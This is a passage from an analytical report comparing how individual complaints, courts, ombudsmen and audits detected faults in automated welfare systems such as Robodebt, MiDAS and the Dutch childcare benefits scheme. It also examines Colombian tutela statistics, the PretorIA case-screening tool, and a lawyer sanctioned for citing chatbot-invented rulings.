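Checking a random sample of outcomes would often settle such questions. The Dutch data protection authority recommends random sampling for systems that select people for inspection, because an agency that inspects only the people its algorithm selects learns nothing about the others. Customs could open a small random sample of the shipments that no profile had selected and compare the results with those of its normal inspections. If the random inspections found forbidden goods as often as the normal ones, the profiles would not be improving the selection. Customs would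 first have to start recording what its inspectors find.

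## Systems that both courts and auditors examined

Most of the cases so far involved either a complaint or an audit, but three large welfare scandals, in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, involved both. In each, the government wrongly demanded that people repay benefits, and people contested the decisions one at a time while auditors or ombudsmen examined the same system. None of the challenges was a fast constitutional complaint like the tutela, so they are only indirect evidence of what a tutela would have achieved.

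| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | July 2015 | October 2013 | Risk scoring from 2013; harsh repayment demands before that |
| First individual challenges | Tribunal rulings from 2016 | Rulings by administrative judges, by 2014 | Appeals through the 2010s |
| First audit or ombudsman report | 10 April 2017 | February 2016 | August 2017 |
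| First finding of illegality | Tribunal, 8 March 2017; court, 27 November 2019 | Judges rejected individual fraud findings by 2014 | Highest administrative court, 23 October 2019 |
| Shutdown | November 2019 | August 2015, for automatic fraud findings | October 2019, for the full-repayment rule |
| Repayment | From July 2020, with more compensation due by 2028 | From 2017, with a class settlement in 2024 | Promised in December 2020, then delayed |
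| Legal route | Ordinary appeals, a test case, a class action | Ordinary appeals, class actions | Ordinary appeals |

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a program that Australia's welfare agency used to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's earnings records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The program followed a fixed rule that spread the recorded earnings evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported at the time, and treated any excess as undeclared income.

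According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the agency then wrote to the person and asked for proof, such as payslips that could be several years old. If the person sent nothing, or too little, the program treated the average as correct and issued a debt.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and receives a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The person correctly reports no income while on the benefit. The program averages the annual earnings of 26,000 dollars over the whole year, which gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200 dollars (an invented rate), the program calculates that the person was entitled to only 200 dollars a fortnight. It then bills the person for 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit,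 or 5,200 dollars in total, even though the person owes nothing.

The same calculation would be correct for a person who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and hid it. Both people have the same annual total, so averaging cannot distinguish them.

The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about 751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, as the government argued in its defence, but it had no legal basis for the way it calculated their debts.

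### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed official decisions on their merits. According to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the first rulings that questioned averaging came in 2016. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal, gave the first of five rulings that explained why the debts were unlawful. About 20 months after the program began, he had identified a fault in the whole system by deciding one person's appeal.

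Counts of the rulings against averaging differ. Murphy gives about 29 up to 30 May 2017, and Carney (University of Sydney, 2023) gives 220. The minister cited a figure of 424 from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme. Murphy's count stops more than two years before the program ended, and the other two may use different definitions.

The rulings cancelled individual debts but did not stop the program. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, first-tier hearings were private, with only the applicant present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The agency could have appealed to the second tier, whose decisions were public. Carney says it never did, and he calls this gaming the tribunal. He is not neutral about how the agency treated his own rulings, but The Canberra Times reported that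 the Royal Commission also found that the lack of appeals had "shielded" the responsible department from bad publicity.

When a lawyer at the inquiry asked the manager of the agency's appeals branch why she had not read a key ruling, she said that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). Her answer is partly reasonable, since the 424 rulings against the agency over three years would be only about 1% of the total. But the agency presumably had to recalculate the debt after each loss, so it could have kept a list of the reasons.

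Every tutela ruling goes to Colombia's Constitutional Court. A Colombian agency therefore could not hide a series of defeats by quietly accepting them, but someone at the Court would still have to notice the pattern.

Carney made the legal argument publicly in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), in April of that year. The program ran for another 19 months.

### An ombudsman who received false information

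The Commonwealth Ombudsman had been monitoring the program since July 2016, according to *Inquiry into Centrelink’s compliance program* (Manthorpe, 2019). The office told the Parliament of Australia that it received 331 complaints about debts from the program between November 2016 and March 2017. The office opened its own investigation in January 2017, the same month the agency paused the program to make improvements.

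Glenn (2017) reported the results in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* on 10 April, 33 days after Carney's first ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) lists faults in usability, transparency, planning and testing. But Glenn concluded that the program was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017).

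This was true in a limited sense, because the program in the example above could have reached the correct debt of zero if the person had sent in every payslip. The harder legal question was whether the agency could claim money from people who had not done so.

The Ombudsman did not get honest answers to that question. In 2014 government lawyers had advised that averaging might not comply with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The Royal Commission had already found that officials falsely told the Ombudsman the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. Officials also withheld the instructions that would have exposed this. The anti-corruption body did not refer the senior official to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible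 evidence.

An investigation that wrongly clears a system can do more harm than no investigation, because the agency can then cite it against its critics. The agency resumed the program after Glenn's report, and most of the people it targeted were targeted after early 2017, according to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on the earlier recommendations, but the agency could carry them out in full and still average people's income.

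Carney had to decide whether one debt was valid, and the claimant won if the agency could not prove it. Glenn was examining a whole program and relied on the departments to explain its legal basis. Because their tasks differed, it would be unfair to conclude that tribunals are generally better than ombudsmen at recognising illegality.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies bring important first-tier rulings to the attention of senior officials and that the new tribunal publish them. It also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

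### Who stopped Robodebt

In 2019 two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The agency cancelled the first woman's debt before a judge could rule, which left the court with nothing to decide. The second case, brought by Deanna Amato, went further. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and on the 27th it consented to a declaration that Amato's debt was invalid. (The Federal Court page dates the program's final end to June 2020.)

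Amato's case was an ordinary lawsuit about one official decision. The class action began on 19 November 2019, after the Solicitor-General's advice, so it can't be why the government sought that advice. But a law firm had announced in mid-September that it was investigating a class action, which may have added to the pressure on the government.

The class action probably did more to secure the refunds. Fraser and Stardust describe the repayment of 751 million dollars as part of the class action's settlement, but according to Murphy, the government had already announced refunds in May 2020, while the case was pending. The settlement added 112 million dollars.

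The claimants' lawyers had little evidence that ministers or officials had known the program was unlawful, and Murphy thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the lawyers had not obtained during the class action. Those documents supported a new claim that officials had known the program was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the first settlement and approved up to 548.5 million dollars more. Even a large law firm with a strong case had needed a public inquiry to get this evidence.

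The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. Murphy's figures imply that about 446,000 people had debts that came at least initially from averaging, so fewer than a third registered. The agency had sent eligible people notices by mail, email, text message or online inbox, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Beach expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the program began.

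### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused people of unemployment insurance fraud, a more serious charge than being overpaid. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how the software searched up to six years of records for discrepancies. Some of these discrepancies resulted from the same mistake as in Australia, which was to spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, including weeks without work.

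When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and gave them ten days to reply. Many people no longer claimed benefits, so they had no reason to log in, and the agency did not email, write or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If they didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded fraud without human review. The agency then demanded up to four times the original benefit plus interest, in letters that did not explain the facts behind the accusation. People had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the decision too late.

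Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused more than 40,000 people. Some reached an administrative judge through an ordinary appeal, and one judge called the agency's evidence "laughable". In Gilman's view, there were enough such cases by 2014 to alert the agency. According to reporting that Gilman cites, its managers instead complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who pressured those judges.

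Claimants and a legal organisation that had received hundreds of calls filed a federal class action, *Zynda*, in 2015. It relied partly on the Constitution, but it was an ordinary lawsuit with no ten-day limit. The agency stopped the automatic findings that August. Gilman credits the lawsuit, federal pressure, press coverage and public anger for this change, but their separate effects are impossible to measure. In the February 2017 settlement, the state agreed that a person would review every accusation.

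The state audit came in February 2016 (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, *Archive 2016*), half a year after the automatic findings had stopped. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the auditors charted a backlog of appeals that had peaked above 26,000 in April 2015, and that a second audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Although the audits did not discover the scandal, they helped show that appeals had revealed only part of it because people who do not receive a proper notice cannot appeal in time.

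### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, is often quoted without its denominator. Two other figures give a different impression.

| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| About 22,000 fraud findings that the computer made | 93% did not involve fraud |
| Reviewed part of a second batch of about 28,000 | Agency reversed 47.5% |
| Fraud findings that people appealed | Judges upheld 8% |

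The Associated Press (2017) noted that the first figure applies to cases that the computer decided. Gilman attributes the review to the agency in her main text, but she also quotes a federal appeals court that attributes it to the state's Auditor General. The agency seems more likely, because it was still reviewing other cases the next year. The figure for the second batch comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had apparently played some part in the cases in that batch. If the rate of 47.5% had held for the whole second batch, about 68% of the combined 50,000 findings would have been wrong, which is still a terrible record but well below 93%.

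Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes the figure for appeals to the state auditors and describes it as a 92% error rate. That description is misleading because people who appeal are not a random sample. The agency lost more than nine in ten appeals, far more than the half that Priest and Klein's model predicts, so it was plainly not dropping its weak cases. The later review showed that the accusations people had not appealed were often wrong too.

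A reversed fraud finding also does not prove that the person was paid the right amount. Someone could have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, and MiDAS treated such mistakes as fraud.

In 2017 the state refunded 20.8 million US dollars. In *Bauserman*, a class action in the state courts, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could seek money for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. The case did not settle until 2024, for 20 million dollars. Its legal basis resembles that of a constitutional complaint, but it moved far more slowly than a tutela.

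A later audit found that the agency had also made the opposite error. It had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time over a 20-month period and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The auditors blamed faulty programming. The agency "partially" agreed, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), and pointed to the demands of the pandemic. People don't appeal a penalty for being too small, so appeals would not have revealed this fault.

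### Dutch parents who appealed and lost

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal against demands to repay childcare benefits, which covered part of the cost of day care, but for years the courts ruled against them. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose which applications to check. Gilman reports that the model associated low income and ethnic minorities with a higher risk of fraud, and that the authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents.

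The tax authority used the model to choose whom to check, but a legal rule made the consequences severe. Suppose day care cost 10,000 euros, the state paid 9,000, and the parents owed the remaining 1,000. If they could prove they had paid only 900 of that 1,000, the tax authority reclaimed all 9,000 euros. A proportional rule would have recognised costs of 9,900 euros and a benefit of 8,910, leaving a debt of 90.

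Parents could see the debt, and many appealed. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, read the law as requiring full repayment, and lower courts generally followed it. A parent could therefore prove that the consequences were absurdly harsh and still lose, and the case would have looked like a false alarm in complaint statistics.

The detection model described earlier treated complaints as independent, but if all judges follow the same wrong interpretation, a thousand appeals may be no more likely to succeed than one.

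The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped in 2014 because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. He found the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended an apology and compensation. He recognised the unfairness to these families much better than the courts did. But he could not order the authority to pay, and he had examined one group of parents rather than the risk model.

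On 23 October 2019, 26 months after the Ombudsman's report, the Council of State changed its interpretation and held that the tax authority could reduce the amount it reclaimed. The Dutch data protection authority examined the model separately and found in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Individual appeals were poorly suited to finding this discrimination, since parents could see what they owed but not why the model had selected them.

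A parliamentary inquiry criticised both the courts and the government in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Council of State reviewed its own role in 2021 and concluded that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. Its president for administrative cases apologised to the parents. Each affected parent was promised 30,000 euros in compensation, but Gilman notes that payments were late.

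### SyRI and people who did not know

By contrast, people flagged by the Dutch risk-scoring system SyRI received no demand for money and no individual notice, so organisations had to act for them. In 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups, later joined by the country's largest trade union, sued the state in an ordinary civil court. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, and the government did not appeal.

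The organisations challenged the law itself, so they did not need to find a victim with a wrong score. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the court could not check how it worked. The court ruled that the law provided too little transparency and too few safeguards. The Dutch auditors found the same kind of fault in several of the nine algorithms, but such a fault does not show how many people SyRI flagged wrongly.

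Fraser and Stardust group SyRI with Robodebt and MiDAS as systems that each harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The SyRI ruling does not support a figure that high for SyRI. It is good evidence that organisations can stop a system that the people affected could not see, but it provides little evidence about the system's errors.

### The three scandals on the five measures

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Childcare benefits |
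|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | About 20 months to Carney's ruling | At most about 15 months to the first judges' rulings | About three years to the Ombudsman's report |
| Share found | One fault in the rule, but about 0.1% of the unlawful debts | Unknown share of the accusations | Few before 2019, because parents lost |
| False alarms | Unknown, since some people had been overpaid | Judges upheld 8% of appealed findings | Courts wrongly treated many justified appeals as unfounded |
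| Who identified the cause | Tribunal members | Judges, lawyers and later reviewers | Ombudsman and court for repayment; data protection authority for the model |
| Who corrected the system | Government, facing a court case | Agency, facing a lawsuit and federal pressure | Highest court, then the government |

The share of 0.1% compares the 424 tribunal rulings with the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts.

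In Australia, the main delay came after the failure had been detected. The government took almost 33 months to concede what Carney had found in his first ruling, considerably longer than he had taken to reach it. In the Netherlands, the 26 months between the Ombudsman's report and the court's change of course were also harmful, although the delay before the report was longer. An agency that already suspects its program is unlawful needs someone who can force it to stop, not a better detector.

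A tutela would have helped with some of this. A Robodebt recipient with payslips could have had a binding ruling within ten days, and an agency that disobeyed it would have risked fines and arrests. But the Australian tribunal was already cancelling individual debts without stopping the program, and a tutela judge might have done no more. In the Dutch case, a local judge might have applied a fundamental right to set the repayment rule aside for one family. But the judge would have been at least as likely to follow the highest court, or to tell the parents to use the ordinary appeal.

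### Why famous scandals are a biased sample

These systems are famous because they went wrong for years. If a single complaint or audit had led to a quick repair, hardly anyone would have written about them. Suppose that 100 government programs each contain a serious fault, and that complaints lead to the repair of 50 within months and audits to the repair of 30. Nobody finds the faults in another 15, and the last five programs continue until they become scandals. A researcher who studied only the scandals would conclude that complaints and audits nearly always fail, although they had led to repairs in 80 of the 100 programs.

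The 15 unknown faults distort the comparison in another way. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority all sent people demands for money, which are easier to notice than a benefit withheld without notice. This gives complaints an advantage in famous cases that they may not have with faults in general.

The collections that researchers use can inherit this bias. Stewart's survey drew partly on already well-known disputes, and he lists administrative appeals and informal settlements with regulators among the types he may have missed. Carney's unpublished rulings decided such appeals. Few people outside the tribunal and the agency would have known about the rulings without the later litigation and public inquiry.

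A fairer test would start with every automated system a government introduced in a given year, before anyone knew which ones would fail. Researchers would follow them for perhaps five years, check random samples of decisions, and record whether a complaint or an audit first revealed each confirmed fault. They would also need access to private rulings and internal legal advice, because these contained the earliest warnings in Australia.

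## Court statistics and surveys: how many people complain, and who

Colombia already has part of the data for such a test, because its Constitutional Court can count almost all complaints. But the court's records do not identify which complaints concern software, and no court record can include people who never complained.

### Growth since the 1990s

Officials usually describe the growth of the tutela in daily averages. The Court received about 160 a day in the early years, about 2,400 in 2019 and 5,000 in 2026, according to Universidad del Rosario (2026). In August 2026 the Court's president gave a higher figure, 5,600, which Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario* (2026) called scandalous.

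These averages exaggerate the growth, because the early one divides 57,800 files a year by all 365 days, while the later one probably counts only working days. For 2026, Noticias RCN's *¿Cuáles son las cinco entidades más entuteladas de Colombia?* (2026) gives an average of about 3,200 per calendar day from January to August, which is close to 5,000 per working day. Monthly averages are easier to compare. The Ministerio de Salud's *Informe de tutelas por vulneración del derecho a la salud* (2026) gives a total of 923,397 for 2025, so the figure for the last four months of that year follows by subtraction.

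| Period | Files | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | 57,800 a year | 4,800 |
| 2019 | About 600,000 (2,400 on each of 250 working days) | 50,000 |
| January to August 2025 | 619,649 | 77,500 |
| September to December 2025 | 303,748 | 75,900 |
| January to August 2026 | 781,484 | 97,700 |

The number has grown about 20-fold on this basis, or 31-fold going by the daily averages. It was flat during 2025 and then jumped by more than a quarter. Some of the jump may be due to timing, because the Court counts files when they arrive and local courts sometimes send them late. For example, the file of the 24 women who sought Ingreso Solidario took 20 months to reach the Court.

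Colombia has about 53 million people, so the 2025 total is roughly 17 tutelas per 1,000 people. The number of people who filed is smaller because one person can file several times.

### What the complaints are about

Health accounted for 312,570 of the tutelas in 2025, or 33.8%. For 2026, Noticias RCN lists the five bodies or groups of bodies that people sued most often, with their shares. The file counts below are those shares multiplied by the eight-month total.

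| Respondent | Share of files | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Nueva EPS, a health insurer | 11.2% | 87,500 |
| Mobility and transit offices | 10.6% | 82,800 |
| Courts | 5.3% | 41,400 |
| Fomag, the teachers' benefits fund | 1.9% | 14,800 |
| Local finance offices | 1.2% | 9,400 |

The mobility and transit offices are the most interesting here because they impose the camera fines. But they also issue licences and handle tickets that police officers write by hand, and many drivers may complain only that an office ignored a letter. The 82,800 files are therefore an upper limit on camera-fine complaints against these offices, and the true number could be far lower. In tutelas against courts, a second judge might notice a quotation that a chatbot invented.

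Claimants won 78% of the health cases. The overall success rate is less certain. According to the subheading of the RCN article, judges granted 40% of tutelas at first instance, but according to the text, they resolved 40%. Judges have to resolve every tutela at first instance, so "granted" makes more sense. If that is right, and health still makes up about a third of all tutelas, the success rate for the rest is about 21%.

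A patient with a doctor's prescription has strong proof, while a driver with a fine often has to show that no other remedy would work, so the gap in success rates does not mean that health insurers make nearly four times as many mistakes as other bodies. The success rate also leaves out some real failures. For example, the Constitutional Court denied the tutelas of the two owners from Arjona after finding a violation.

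### One ministry's caseload

If a faulty program started refusing people, complaints against the agency that used it should rise. The Health Ministry publishes quarterly counts of the tutelas it handles and of contempt proceedings over disobeyed rulings in its *Acciones constitucionales* reports (Ministerio de Salud, 2025; 2026).

| Quarter | Tutelas | Change | Contempt proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
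| First, 2025 | 17,763 | – | 155 |
| Second, 2025 | 15,473 | −13% | 160 |
| Third, 2025 | 21,477 | +39% | 322 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 18,815 | −12% | 408 |
| First, 2026 | 19,380 | +3% | 572 |

If people complained independently and at a steady rate, chance would typically move a quarterly count of 18,000 by only about 130. The actual changes were mostly in the thousands, so something other than chance caused them. The cause could have been a software change, a medicine shortage, an insurer in trouble, or judges starting to bring the ministry into cases against insurers, and the counts do not show which. Contempt proceedings nearly quadrupled in a year while tutelas rose by 9%, which suggests that at least part of the trouble arose after the rulings.

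A fault in one program would not show up in these totals. Suppose a program normally leads to 200 tutelas a quarter and a faulty update adds another 100. In a total of 18,000, this is a rise of about half a percent, far smaller than the usual swings. In a separate count for that program, the extra 100 tutelas would be a rise of 50% and about seven times the typical chance variation of 14 tutelas.

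Even a clear rise in the separate count would not prove that the update caused it, because the agency might have tightened its rules in the same week. A staggered release would provide the best evidence. If complaints rose in March at ten offices that received the update that month, and in June at ten similar offices that received it then, a change in national policy could hardly explain the pattern. The analyst would need the release dates and the number of decisions each office made, which only the agency has.

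### Records that would make software errors countable

The Constitutional Court's database of health tutelas, which it shares with the ministry, has eight fields: the file number, the date the file reached the Court's secretariat, the claimant, the respondent, the judge at each of two levels, and the type of decision at each level. It has no field for the cause of the complaint or the program behind a decision. A tutela from a family that a filter removed from a benefit list would therefore look the same as one about an unanswered letter to the same agency.

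Even the respondent's name is hard to use, because court staff type it as free text, with spelling mistakes, abbreviations, outdated names and sometimes several respondents at once. The Ministerio de Salud cleans the text, separates the names and sorts them into 15 categories by keyword. It then gives each file a single category, preferring bodies that insure or treat patients over those that only supervise. This leaves 291,143 files against bodies in the health system. The method works for counting complaints against insurers, but it hides the role of any other agency named in the same file.

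The ministry also collects its own data, in more detail. Since January 2025, insurers, hospitals, local governments and the prison service have had to report their health tutelas every six months, and the number of fields about each case rose from 14 to 19. The Ministerio de Salud's *Circular Externa No. 015 de 2026* (2026) continues the system, with codes for the legal problem, the cause and what the claimant asked for. A similar set of codes would suit complaints about automated decisions:

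- the program that prepared or made the decision, with its version and date
- whether an official looked at the case before the decision took effect
- the type of error, such as a wrong record, a missing notice or a faulty rule
- whether the judge decided the merits or found the claim inadmissible
- whether the agency corrected only the claimant's file or the program too

The claimant usually cannot name the program, but the agency can, and it could add the name to the sworn report that it already has to send the judge. Colombia's 2025 transparency directive requires an annual survey of government systems, which could provide a standard list of names. An agency might still deny that a program was involved, or not know whether one was.

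Health tutelas also show how slowly this can go. In 2008 the Constitutional Court ordered the ministry to measure them every year and explain any failure to reduce them. It rated compliance as low in 2016, medium in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and low again in September 2025. The bodies that people sue also write the reports, so they have a reason to choose the mildest code. When the ministry adds new kinds of reporting body, the number of reported cases can rise even if patients have no more problems.

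A sample would be quicker. Suppose trained readers coded 2,000 of the 923,397 files from 2025, chosen at random, and found that 20 concerned an automated decision. They could estimate with 95% confidence that the national total was between about 5,600 and 14,200. They would still miss cases in which neither side mentioned the software, but the estimate would be far better than a list of famous rulings. The ministry already reads a sample of health files each year.

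### How few rulings the Constitutional Court reviews

In April 2022, two judges had a batch of 54,315 tutela files to consider, plus some left over from earlier batches, according to an order of the Corte Constitucional (2022). At that monthly rate, the Court would have received about 650,000 files that year. In 2022, 1,893 matters entered the offices of the Court's judges, according to statistics from the Rama Judicial. Some offices reported for only part of the year, but the total also included challenges to laws and disputes between courts, so the share of tutelas that reached full review was probably well below 0.3%.

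One judge's record gives a closer estimate of the share of files the Court reviews. Cristina Pardo issued 317 tutela rulings in eight years on the Court, or about 40 a year (Corte Constitucional, 2025). If the other eight judges ruled at the same rate, the Court issued roughly 360 a year. That is one ruling for every 1,800 files at 2022 volume and one for every 2,600 at 2025 volume. The share of files reviewed is somewhat higher than these ratios suggest, because a single ruling can decide several files.

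If the Court chose cases at random, a fault that led to 50 tutelas in 2025 would have had about a 2% chance of reaching it. Its criteria actually favour faults that affect many people, but somebody first has to notice that the 50 files involve the same fault.

### What an error in PretorIA could hide

PretorIA, the Court's search tool, could help with this. It grew out of Prometea, a program from the law faculty of the University of Buenos Aires that the Court began testing in 2019. According to the University of Oxford, PretorIA was originally meant to make decisions itself.

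Descriptions of PretorIA's influence differ. The Oxford page says people still review every case individually. Erick Rincón Cárdenas, dean of law at the Universidad del Rosario, said that PretorIA selects cases by the judges' criteria but does not replace their decision. The university's article compares the process to a dark box and calls for strict supervision. About 5,000 files arrive each working day, so even if a person reviews every file, they may spend only moments on one that the tool has not marked.

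PretorIA could have high overall accuracy and still miss important files. The Oxford page gives an accuracy of 96% for Prometea in identifying relevant cases. Suppose 45 of the 4,500 files PretorIA processes in a day concern a rare problem. A tool that missed all 45 and labelled every other file correctly would be 99% accurate. The Court would need to know what share of the 45 the tool found.

Faults in government software are likely to be missed, because claimants rarely describe them as such. Flor, the mother in Puerto Colombia, did not know about the filter when she filed, so a search for "algorithm" would not have found her complaint. A tool that groups similar complaints might do better, if other families used similar words. Scanned pages and handwritten complaints may be harder for it to read, which would put people without a computer at a disadvantage.

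Nobody outside the Court would notice such an error. Claimants have no right to selection, so a file the tool overlooked ends the same way as one a judge read and declined. The Court could check by having staff read a random sample of unmarked files each month and count how many should have been marked. If they read 300 and found none, they could be 95% confident that the share was below about 1%, though 1% of 4,500 files a day is still 45.

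PretorIA could also fill some of the gaps in the database. The Health Ministry has asked for access to classify tutelas by more than the respondent's name, and in April 2026 the ministry was waiting for training.

### Are chatbots increasing the number of complaints?

Chatbots make it easier to write a complaint, and a great many people were using them when the number of complaints jumped in 2026, but this timing is only weak evidence that chatbots caused the jump. Chatbots cannot explain most of the long-term growth, since the annual number had already reached about 600,000 by 2019. Health tutelas rose by 34.1% in 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use, according to ombudsman figures in Sur's *Las tutelas el termómetro de un sistema de salud que no aprende*, but the timing does not show what caused that rise.

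Problems in the health system are a strong rival explanation. The Council of State suspended a decree that had moved thousands of patients to Nueva EPS, according to Colombia One's *The Council of State Suspends Decree that Transferred Thousands of Users*. It described the insurer as insolvent and pointed to rising tutelas and poor compliance with rulings. But Nueva EPS cannot explain the whole increase. Even if nobody had sued it in the first eight months of 2025, tutelas against everyone else would have risen by about 74,000, or 12%.

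Agencies that ignore letters are another cause. An opinion column, Semana's *La IA contra la congestión judicial* (2026), attributes almost half a million proceedings a year to unanswered requests to the state. Unanswered requests would explain why the total is high, but they explain the jump only if agencies have become worse at replying. Law firms could also raise the number by using ordinary templates to file many similar claims. Juzto, for example, was sending Bogotá's traffic office hundreds of requests in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

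Looking for machine-written text would not reliably separate these causes. The Oxford page mentions a defence lawyer who rejected an indictment in 2025 because an AI tool had estimated that a chatbot wrote 87% of it. Such tools make mistakes, and formal legal prose is formulaic even when a person writes it. Even a perfect detector of chatbot-written complaints could not show whether the person would have complained without a chatbot. A better test would compare online complaints with in-person ones, before and after chatbots became common, at an agency whose rules and workload had not changed.

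Some direct evidence of growing use comes from Australia. *The Moving Frontier* (Newhouse, Ramesh and de Silva, 2026) describes Hear Me Out, a free platform launched in New South Wales in March 2025. Users describe a problem in plain language, and the software suggests which of more than 75 complaint bodies to approach and helps write the complaint. In a six-month pilot, it helped with more than 400 complaints. Monthly "conversions", as its operators call them, rose from 227 in March 2026 to 1,351 in September 2026.

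A sixfold rise is easier to achieve from a low base. Newhouse and colleagues also work for the organisation that runs the platform, and they do not define "conversion", which could mean a finished complaint or only a click. The platform sends people to complaint bodies rather than courts. So the figures show that people want help writing complaints, but not that any institution received more of them.

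More complaints would not necessarily reveal more faults. In the filing model described earlier, doubling the number of complainants doubles the opportunities for a judge to recognise a fault, but the gain disappears if busier judges are half as likely to recognise one in each complaint. This could happen in Colombia. El Espectador's *Jueces penales denuncian sobrecarga por tutelas y falta de presupuesto* (2026) reports that criminal judges there joined a national protest in November 2026 over too many tutelas and too little money.

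### A lawyer who cited ten rulings that did not exist

Chatbots can also increase the work each case takes. In *AC739-2026* (Corte Suprema de Justicia, 2026), a lawyer asked the Supreme Court to reopen a final judgment. The request cited six Supreme Court rulings that do not exist and two real Constitutional Court rulings on other subjects, one of them sewerage. It also attributed invented text to an article of the procedural code.

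On 4 November 2025 the Court told the lawyer that it could not find the rulings and asked for an explanation. The lawyer blamed a copying error and filed a corrected version that cited four new rulings, with case numbers, judges' names, dates and quotations. The Court's case law office could not find these either. In December the lawyer admitted that the errors had possibly come from an AI program.

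On 13 February 2026 the Court fined the lawyer 15 monthly minimum wages and referred the matter to the disciplinary authorities. The fine was near the bottom of the legal range of 10 to 50 because the Court had not warned lawyers about the risk before, but it counted the second set of fabrications against the lawyer.

This was not a tutela, and one case cannot show how many filings contain invented rulings. But it does show that false citations can be easier to discover in a lawyer's filing than in a court's own ruling, because a judge has to read the filing before deciding and the other side has a strong reason to challenge it. In the Sincelejo case, the tribunal's false quotations would have stood if the creditor had not filed a tutela.

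Invented citations should also do less damage in a tutela, because claimants do not have to cite any law. Under the Supreme Court's general rule, a judge should ignore a false source and decide the case on its merits, so a claimant with a real grievance could still win with a bad chatbot draft. Invented facts would be more dangerous, particularly if an agency misses its deadline and the judge takes the claimant's account as true.

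### Who complains

Colombian courts receive many tutelas, but only 26.3% of Colombians considered using the justice system to resolve their needs, according to a survey in the 2024 *Justicia Cómo Vamos* report by the Corporación Excelencia en la Justicia, a non-profit organisation that studies the courts. The Universidad del Rosario article attributes this to inefficiency and lack of trust.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The survey covers the whole justice system, including slow and expensive lawsuits, and records what people considered doing rather than what they did. The article does not specify whether the 26.3% is a share of all adults or only of those with a legal problem. Nor is it an estimate of how many people wrongly refused by a program would file a tutela, a share that could be much lower. In Robodebt, for example, tribunals ruled against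 the averaging method about once for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt, although that figure counts rulings, not everyone who appealed.

The rate that Noticias RCN reports for the islands of San Andrés, 24 tutelas per 100,000 inhabitants, cannot be right. Noticias RCN calls it the highest in the country, but the national average for the same eight months was about 1,500 per 100,000. A rate of 24 per 1,000 would be plausible.

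Comparing departments for a single insurer is more informative. People filed 14,466 tutelas against Nueva EPS in Antioquia and 5,860 in Caldas. Antioquia has about seven million inhabitants and Caldas about one million, so the rate per inhabitant was nearly three times as high in Caldas. Nueva EPS may insure a larger share of people in Caldas, it may treat its members there worse, or they may be more willing to complain. An analyst would need the number of members in each department to separate the first explanation from the others, and would need to know how often the insurer wrongly refused or delayed care in each to separate the other two.

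The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. The Ministerio de Salud calculates rates per inhabitant, per insured person and per medical consultation. Take two invented districts with 100,000 inhabitants each:

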